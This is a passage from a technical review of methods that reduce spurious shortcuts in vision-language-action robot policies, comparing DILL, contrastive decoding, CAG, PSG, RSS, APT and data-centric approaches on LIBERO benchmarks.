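DILL keeps the VLA's backbone but adds two small prediction heads in front of the part that produces actions, so it only loosely preserves the architecture. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first alter short video clips of robots at work by changing the viewpoint, the surroundings, the camera or the image quality. A task encoder learns to give similar vectors to differently altered versions of the same clip. A domain encoder learns to give similar vectors to different clips altered in the same way. A further loss discourages the two encoders from representing the same information.

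The policy then learns to predict the task vector of the next few images from the current image and the instruction. A second head represents the current scene, and another loss discourages it from encoding the information in the domain vector. The robot's movement depends only on the outputs of these two heads. Neither encoder is needed after training.

In Xing and colleagues' crossed camera test, the base policy never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. With DILL, success rose to 58 per cent and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. Only the DILL policy was trained on the altered clips, so the improvement could come from the new losses, the more varied images, or both.

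A comparison on LIBERO-Plus does separate them. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first two policies were trained on the same altered recordings.

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy with altered recordings | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |

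DILL did much better than the base policy under every change, so varied images alone do not explain its robustness. It did worse than OpenVLA-OFT with new lighting and backgrounds. Its average was higher than OpenVLA-OFT's because of its results under camera changes and image noise, which are kinds of alteration its encoders were trained on. All four are nuisance changes, so this table contains no evidence about new requests or moved objects.

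### Comparing predictions with and without the target

The remaining remedies leave the weights unchanged. They run the trained policy on the real input and on a version with something missing, and then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, remove the target object from the image. If o is the original image and ô the image without the object, the new distribution of actions is

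π*(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π(a | o, ℓ) × [π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | ô, ℓ)]^α

where α ≥ 0 sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a policy told to lift the spoon gives a probability of 0.4 to reaching for the spoon and 0.6 to reaching for the cup. After a program erases the spoon from the image, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the method multiplies each original probability by the ratio of the original to the new one, which gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the spoon and 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 for the cup. The probability of reaching for the spoon therefore rises to 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. With α = 0.2, the value that worked best for π0, it rises only to 0.49. If erasing the spoon didn't change the prediction, both ratios would be 1 and the method would have no effect.

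To create ô, an object detector finds the target in the first image, a second model tracks it through the episode, and a third fills in the background where it stood. π0 produces movements without giving their probabilities, so Wu and colleagues generate 24 candidates from each image and estimate a smooth probability distribution from them. They treat the dimensions of the movement as independent, which is a rough approximation when the candidates head for two different objects. If half go left and forwards and half go right and backwards, the estimate also gives weight to going left and backwards, where there may be no object.

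Across nine simulated tasks in SimplerEnv, with 300 trials per task, the method raised the average success rate from 16.8 to 25.3 per cent for OpenVLA, from 13.8 to 17.9 per cent for Octo (an older, smaller policy), and from 63.9 to 69.6 per cent for π0. On six real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, π0's success rate more than doubled, though it stacked cubes in only two of 20 trials, up from one. Tasks took 24 per cent longer to complete on average.

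Wu and colleagues also changed the brightness, the table's texture, the spatial arrangement and the distracting objects, and the corrected policies did better than the originals under every change. None of these tests used an instruction for a different object in a familiar scene. The method could help in that case, but part of the improvement would come from the detector, which has to identify the object the instruction refers to before the correction can begin.

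### Comparing predictions with and without the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from Fang and colleagues, removes the instruction instead of the object and works directly on the predicted movements:

a_CAG = a₀ + ω(a_ℓ − a₀)

Here a_ℓ is the prediction with the instruction and a₀ is the prediction without it. With ω = 1 the policy behaves as usual, and larger values amplify the instruction's effect on the prediction.

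Suppose the cup is on the left and the spoon on the right. Without an instruction the policy moves the gripper 2 centimetres to the left, and with "lift the spoon" it moves it 1 centimetre to the left. The instruction shifts the movement towards the spoon, but not far enough. If this shift is multiplied by ω = 1.5, the gripper still moves half a centimetre to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 1 centimetre to the right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. They found that excessive values made the movements inaccurate.

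The simplest version gets a₀ by giving the ordinary policy an empty instruction. A second version trains a separate policy on images alone. The table shows average success on LIBERO-CF. "Original" means the robot completed the scene's original task instead of the requested one. X-VLA is a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters.

| Policy | Requested: no CAG | Requested: empty instruction | Requested: separate policy | Original: no CAG | Original: empty instruction | Original: separate policy |
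|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 31.1 |

CAG reduced how often π0 completed the wrong task more than it increased how often π0 completed the right one. With a separate policy, π0 completed the original task 19 points less often but the requested one less than a point more often, so most of the episodes that CAG diverted from the original task ended with neither task completed. The share of trials in which π0 touched the requested object rose by more than 8 points, so part of the reason is that π0 could find the object and still fail the task.

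Image generators that use this kind of guidance usually learn both predictions in one network, by leaving the text out of some training examples. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, its success on requested tasks in the Spatial part of LIBERO-CF fell from 24.4 to 3.7 per cent. Training on some examples without the instruction evidently made the policy more likely to ignore it.

For the real-robot trials, π0.5 was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two others. Objects deliberately held out of training had no demonstrations. Each instruction had ten trials. CAG, with a separately trained policy for a₀, raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points and raised the share of trials in which the robot attempted the requested task by 9.4 points.

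CAG helped more when the instruction named a different kind of object than when it picked out one of several identical objects by position. When the robot had practised picking up a roll of tape and was asked for mustard or a can of Pringles, it went for the requested object in 14 of 20 trials without CAG and in all 20 with it. When it had practised taking the middle of three identical cups in a row and was asked for the left or right one, it went for the correct cup in 5 of 20 trials without CAG and 7 with it. The policy may have been unable to tell which cup the words meant, and CAG, which exaggerates the words' effect, could not give it that ability.

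Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations of the less practised tasks. The table shows successes out of 40 across four of these tasks.

| Demonstrations of each task | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

With one demonstration per task, CAG helped about as much as a second demonstration would have. With no demonstrations, all eight successes came from one of the four tasks. CAG therefore complements extra data, and a few demonstrations of the alternative tasks provide much of the same benefit. CAG increased the time to compute each chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the version with a separate policy nearly doubled the memory required.

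### Why one coefficient can strengthen the wrong effect

CAG exaggerates whatever the instruction changes in the robot's actions, on the assumption that those changes are useful. Zhang and colleagues showed, by cutting pathways in π0.5, that this assumption does not always hold. The instruction can steer the arm towards an object's current position through the image tokens and towards its old position through the direct pathway.

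Suppose the cup has moved from the back of the table to the front, and the arm would stay still without an instruction. Forward movement is positive. The grounding pathway contributes +0.2 centimetres and the direct pathway −0.6, so the ordinary policy moves the arm −0.4 centimetres, towards the cup's old place. CAG moves it further in the wrong direction, by −0.6 centimetres with ω = 1.5 and −1.2 with ω = 3. If the contributions were +0.6 and −0.2, the same guidance would help by moving the arm further towards the cup.

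Zhang and colleagues got opposite results for two objects when they applied CAG to π0.5 after objects had swapped places. The number of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the orange juice rose from 14 to 47 out of 50. For the alphabet soup, the number fell from 21 to 5, and most of the first grasps were of the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), gives each pathway its own coefficient. At each of π0.5's ten generation steps, PSG computes the usual velocity v and two others: v₁, the velocity with the grounding pathway closed, and v₂, the velocity with the direct pathway closed. The effects of the two pathways are

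v_g = v − v₁ and v_d = v − v₂

and the corrected velocity is

ṽ = v + a v_g − b v_d

With a = b = 0, this is the ordinary policy. Zhang and colleagues use a = 5 and b = 1, which strengthens the grounding effect and subtracts all of the direct effect. In the example with the cup, ṽ = −0.4 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the arm moves forwards. The example assumes that the contributions add up exactly, which they need not do in a real network. PSG does not change how the gripper opens and closes.

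For v₁, PSG stops the main camera's tokens from attending to object names in the instruction but not to its other words, because the grounding effect comes from those names. For v₂, it hides the whole instruction from the action tokens. Hiding only the requested object's name from the action tokens barely changed the number of reaches (30 out of 200 instead of 29), so the shortcut does not depend on that name alone.

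### What PSG achieves and where it fails

In the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO, with the requested object moved, PSG raised π0.5's reach rate from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and its success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The ordinary policy and PSG ran from the same 500 starting points. PSG reached the object in every episode where the ordinary policy did, and in 153 others. Repeating the test with different random noise gave almost the same rates.

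The researchers had chosen a and b using eleven tasks, three of them from this suite. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that selection, success still doubled, from 13.9 to 28.2 per cent, though the gain was smaller. The exact value of a matters little, since the sampler reached the object in 98 to 107 of 200 episodes with any value from 1 to 8, compared with 42 for the ordinary policy. It reached the object in 89 episodes when it only strengthened grounding and in 75 when it only removed the direct effect.

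Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. PSG also helped less with new instructions than with moved objects. When only the instruction changed, PSG raised average success over three suites from 29.6 to 34.3 per cent. All of these trials were in simulation.

Results for moved objects varied widely around the average. With PSG, the gripper reached the milk in 46 of 50 episodes, compared with none without it. The gripper also reached the orange juice in every episode with PSG, but completed the task in only 14 per cent of them. For four of the ten objects, including the ketchup and the BBQ sauce, no episode succeeded with or without PSG.

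Neither correction improved the arm's aim at the BBQ sauce, the object whose name did not draw attention to it in the earlier measurements. PSG amplifies whatever the grounding pathway already contributes, so it has nothing useful to amplify when the policy cannot locate the object. The same happened with π0, which has largely lost the link between names and objects, and PSG produced only 6 reaches and no successes in 500 episodes.

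PSG helped less when objects were farther from their training positions. When Zhang and colleagues moved ten objects 20 to 30 centimetres, PSG raised the number of reaches from 16 to 67 out of 143. Beyond 30 centimetres, it raised the number from 0 to only 17 out of 246. In the Goal suite, where PSG reached half of the objects moved that far, the researchers replaced the grounding effect with a push in the object's true direction. Reaches rose to 81 per cent, so a stronger signal would have brought the gripper to more of the objects. But success rose only from 13 to 18 per cent, which suggests that the policy often lacked the movements to finish the task in unfamiliar parts of the table.

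PSG needs no detector, object coordinates or further training, but it needs access to the network's attention mask. It runs the backbone twice for each chunk and the action expert 30 times instead of 10. On the researchers' graphics card, each chunk took about 0.25 seconds to compute, slightly longer than with CAG, instead of 0.16.

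## Comparisons of remedies on the same tests

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same policy on the same benchmark. In LIBERO-PRO tests where the instruction is changed to name a different object but the scene stays the same, π0.5 succeeds in 1 per cent of trials in Xu and colleagues' paper on APT, but in 29.6 per cent in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The first figure averages four suites and the second three, but this can't explain the gap, because the second figure would still be 22 per cent if π0.5 had failed every trial in the fourth suite.

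Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary π0.5 with four remedies on the same tests. Two of them, CAG and PSG, correct π0.5's predictions while the robot runs. The other two, APT and Residual Semantic Steering (RSS), are trained policies. APT's action expert learns to move before it learns language.

### Residual Semantic Steering

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a change to the training data with a correction at run time. A language model rewrites each training instruction in several ways, and the policy learns to produce the same movement for all of them. At run time, the policy makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it, and combines them with the same formula as CAG. Zhan and colleagues regard the prediction without the instruction as the robot's visual habit, which the formula partly subtracts.

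In their own tests, Zhan and colleagues mostly corrupt or reword the instruction. With a blank instruction, π0.5's success on LIBERO rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which they count as greater robustness. But a policy without an instruction can succeed only by inferring the task from the scene, so this gain is not evidence of better language use. The formula can't explain the gain, because the two predictions are the same when the instruction is blank, so it probably comes from changes in training. Zhan and colleagues also warn that the policy may hesitate when given an instruction as vague as "do something", yet its success with such an instruction rose from 47 to 71 per cent.

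One test did require new combinations of familiar objects and goals. Zhan and colleagues left two Goal tasks out of training, then trained each policy on them briefly. After 10 training steps, the success rate was 31 per cent with RSS and 27 per cent without it. After 100 steps, both rates were 31 per cent.

### Results on the shared tests

The table gives the reach rate, then the success rate, in per cent. The middle columns show averages over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites of LIBERO-PRO, with 50 episodes for each of the 30 tasks. The LIBERO-CF column shows averages over three of that benchmark's four suites. The success rates for APT and RSS on the original tasks come from their developers.

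| Policy | Original tasks (success only) | Objects moved, same instruction | New request, same scene | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 62.6 / 31.7 | 44.6 / 29.6 | 17.7 / 12.3 |
| APT | 96.1 | 54.9 / 18.8 | 50.1 / 30.9 | not tested |
| RSS | 96.6 | 78.7 / 46.1 | 58.8 / 37.1 | not tested |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7 | 61.1 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 24.7 / 17.9 |
| π0.5 with CAG, separate vision-only policy | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.7 / 19.0 |
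| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2 | 76.5 / 44.7 | 50.4 / 34.3 | 30.9 / 18.2 |

APT reached the requested object more often than π0.5 when the request was new, but less often when the object had moved. CAG showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The APT paper reports a similar trade-off in LangForce, which would be consistent with a stronger instruction shortcut. However, RSS and PSG improved performance on both new requests and moved objects, so the two abilities need not conflict.

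Xu and colleagues, who developed APT, found that the version with a frozen backbone had a success rate 17 points higher than π0.5's on new requests. Zhang and colleagues ran the same version on the shared test and found a lead of only 1.3 points, mainly because π0.5 did much better than in the earlier paper.

The averages also hide large differences between suites. RSS's advantage with moved objects comes entirely from the Object suite, where it reached the requested object in 78.8 per cent of episodes, against 22.0 per cent for π0.5. In the Goal suite, RSS reached fewer moved objects than π0.5 (66.8 against 75.8 per cent). RSS and APT also completed fewer new requests there than π0.5 (17.4 and 16.4 against 23.4 per cent), while PSG completed more (33.0 per cent).

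RSS and CAG both start from π0.5 and use nearly the same run-time correction, applied in these tests at the same strength of 1.5. Yet RSS reached moved objects far more often, so most of the difference probably comes from its fine-tuning. For example, after the salad dressing had moved, π0.5 never reached it, with or without CAG or PSG, but RSS reached it in 98 per cent of episodes. Changing the weights was evidently enough to make the same architecture reach the salad dressing. Running RSS's weights without the correction would show how much the correction adds, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

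CAG was the only remedy that substantially reduced success on the original tasks. On the Long suite, it lowered π0.5's success rate from 92.4 to 73.0 per cent, and on one task in that suite from 70 to 8 per cent.

Every policy failed more than half of the trials in each of the three altered conditions. With moved objects, this was partly because every policy failed six Goal and Spatial tasks and the ketchup task in the Object suite. On the other 23 tasks, average success was about 41 per cent for π0.5, 58 per cent with PSG and 60 per cent for RSS.

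RSS, like PSG, did poorly when objects had moved far. When objects in the Goal suite had moved more than 30 centimetres, RSS reached 46 per cent of them, slightly fewer than PSG, and completed only 20 per cent of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues independently found that CAG improves success on new requests in LIBERO-CF. In the results that Fang and colleagues published for the same three suites, π0.5 averages 12.4 per cent success alone, 15.5 per cent when CAG uses an empty instruction as the reference, and 20.0 per cent when it uses a separate vision-only policy. The corresponding figures from Zhang and colleagues are 12.3, 17.9 and 19.0 per cent.

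### Reasons for caution about the ranking

Each row in the table represents a complete policy, and the policies differ in several ways. Compared with π0.5, APT has a smaller backbone from a different family, Qwen3-VL, and its developers pretrained its action expert on different robot recordings. It carries out three actions before computing new ones, while π0.5 carries out five. Any of these differences could explain APT's poor results with moved objects. The fairest test of two-stage training is the comparison within APT's own architecture, where it improved every score.

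RSS shares π0.5's architecture and pretraining, but Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned it themselves, so its weights may differ from those of the released π0.5 for reasons other than the rewritten instructions, such as the length of training.

The main comparison used one random seed for the noise from which policies generate their movements. Zhang and colleagues checked a second seed only for π0.5 and PSG, and only for moved objects in the Object suite. The choice of tasks is probably a greater source of uncertainty. RSS reached eight of the ten moved objects in that suite in at least 94 per cent of episodes and the other two in none. Because success varies so much between tasks, replacing a few of them could reverse the order of RSS and PSG, whose success rates with moved objects differ by only 1.4 points.

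PSG also had an advantage because its developers tuned its settings on some of the test material. Nine of the 11 tasks they used are among the 30 in the comparison, and the tuning covered moved objects and new requests as well as the original scenes. The starting states they used are also among the 50 in the evaluation. CAG ran with the value its own developers had recommended. On the moved-object episodes not used for tuning, PSG succeeded in 28.2 per cent and CAG in 17.1 per cent, which is less than half of PSG's lead on the full suite. Zhang and colleagues report no such check for new requests.

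Finally, the researchers were testing their own method. Selective reporting is less of a concern because they reported that RSS had the higher averages and published results for every task. But no other group has repeated the comparison, and all of it took place in simulation with one robot arm.

### Changing the data with a fixed architecture

The comparison between RSS and CAG suggests that training can matter more than the run-time correction. Lin, Arora and colleagues studied training data on a much larger scale in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Co-training means learning from recordings of the target robot together with other kinds of data. The study used 50 million image-text pairs and about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings, of which only 523 hours came from the target robot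 set-ups.

Researchers trained 89 policies with the same basic architecture and compared them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Image-text data, detailed descriptions of robot and human recordings, and recordings from other robots all improved performance on unseen tasks, altered scenes and requests phrased the way people speak. None of them significantly changed performance on familiar tasks.

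Training the backbone to predict actions as discrete tokens did not help, and one common type, FAST tokens, made results on unseen tasks worse. Knowledge insulation uses these tokens to train the backbone. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tokens might help with much larger robot datasets.

The altered scenes had new lighting, textures, backgrounds and camera settings, so the recorded movements could still work. The real-robot language test was more demanding. It gave three different instructions for each of 15 arrangements of six to eight objects, so a policy that chose its task from the scene alone would usually have done the wrong thing. The policy trained on all the useful kinds of data averaged 69.4 per cent task completion in this test and had a 72.6 per cent success rate on unseen simulated tasks.

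Lin and colleagues report improvements of 45.3 and 36.4 per cent over training on robot data alone, without saying whether these are percentage points. The baselines were about 24 and 36 per cent if they are, or about 48 and 53 per cent if the gains are relative. The improvement is large either way, but the study provides little evidence about the instruction shortcut because it has no test in which a familiar object is moved from a fixed training position.

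Co-training on captioned images does not change the robot recordings, so if the scene reveals the task in those recordings, it still does after co-training. The benefit must therefore come from what the network knows or how it learns. Lin and colleagues found that training on robot data alone degraded the backbone's representations of images and language, while effective co-training preserved them. This supports the view that varied data can protect the backbone without freezing its weights.

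More data can also mean more training, which may help by itself. An extra training phase using one type of token learned from video seemed useful, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers compared it with a stronger policy that had already learned from other robots.

### Giving one scene several instructions

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the robot data more directly, by adding new instructions and actions to images that a robot has already recorded. If a robot drove straight along a corridor, a vision-language model might propose "turn right at the orange table" and match it to the simple command "turn right". A small policy trained on such commands then generates the movement. The training set now contains two movements for the same image, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

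Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower limit on what the instruction contributes. If c is the simple command that describes a movement, then

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

If the recordings contain only one command for a given image, the right-hand side is zero. If four commands are equally common for that image and each instruction matches exactly one of them, it is 2 bits, and a policy that ignored the instruction would incur a substantial penalty in training.

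Rewording instructions, as in RSS, cannot give the policy more reason to distinguish one task from another, because all the versions of an instruction accompany the same movement. This makes RSS's success with moved objects harder to explain, and it may have come from some other part of the fine-tuning.

In navigation tests with 27 instructions in three environments, the added data doubled the success rate. Glossop and colleagues also give this gain as 27 per cent, which fits a doubling only if they mean percentage points. They report another gain of 27 per cent for a robot arm that had to pick and place objects among distractors.

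Relabelling provides no recording of what the camera would have shown after the new movement began, so the policy learns how to start an alternative task but gets no examples of finishing it. That may matter less for turning a wheeled robot than for grasping a cup. Relabelling also leaves every object where it stood, so it does not discourage the instruction shortcut.

### A large model that changes everything at once

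π0.7, from Physical Intelligence, shows how far a developer can get by combining many of these measures. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with five billion parameters that learned from several kinds of robot, human videos, web data and recordings of failures. Its prompts can include the next subtask, ratings of speed and quality, and a generated picture of how the scene should soon look. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from poor recordings without imitating them when asked for good work. It also uses knowledge insulation.

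Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training data, which tests new instructions and new scenes together. They also report that it folded a T-shirt with a robot from which there were no laundry recordings. These abilities are much broader than LIBERO can measure.

If π0.7 follows instructions better than π0.5, the reason could be its generated pictures, its data, its size or the protection of its backbone, so the comparison is not evidence for any one remedy. The generated pictures resemble the marks that VP-VLA draws on the image, because in both cases a separate model shows the policy what to aim for. Ai and colleagues' ablations support a combined effect, since varied data helped when the prompts were detailed.

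Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes tasks that were never in the training data and mentions new kitchen appliances. The most striking example of a new task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model failed at this by itself but succeeded with step-by-step spoken guidance. The developers also found two related episodes in its training data.

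### A comparison of architecture and data

Lin and colleagues varied the data but kept the architecture the same, while most trials of new architectures kept the data the same. Fang and colleagues came closest to varying both, in a real-robot test that combined CAG with different numbers of demonstrations. CAG helped most when the policy had one demonstration of each requested task. The value of a remedy can therefore depend on the data, but CAG is not a change of architecture.

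A controlled experiment could fine-tune one pretrained model in four ways. Two versions would keep the ordinary architecture, and two would have a modified one, for instance without the direct pathway from the instruction to the actions. For each architecture, one version would learn from recordings with one task per scene and fixed object positions, and the other from the same number of recordings with several tasks per scene and varied object positions. All four would need the same amount of training, repeated over several runs.

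The tests would change the request, the object's position, and then both, and would measure reach rate as well as success. The researchers would have to choose all settings on separate tasks. If varied recordings made the ordinary architecture perform as well as the modified one, the modification would mainly compensate for narrow data. If the modified version stayed ahead, it would be worth using even with a well-designed collection of recordings. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many recordings would show whether the modified version's advantage lasts as datasets grow.
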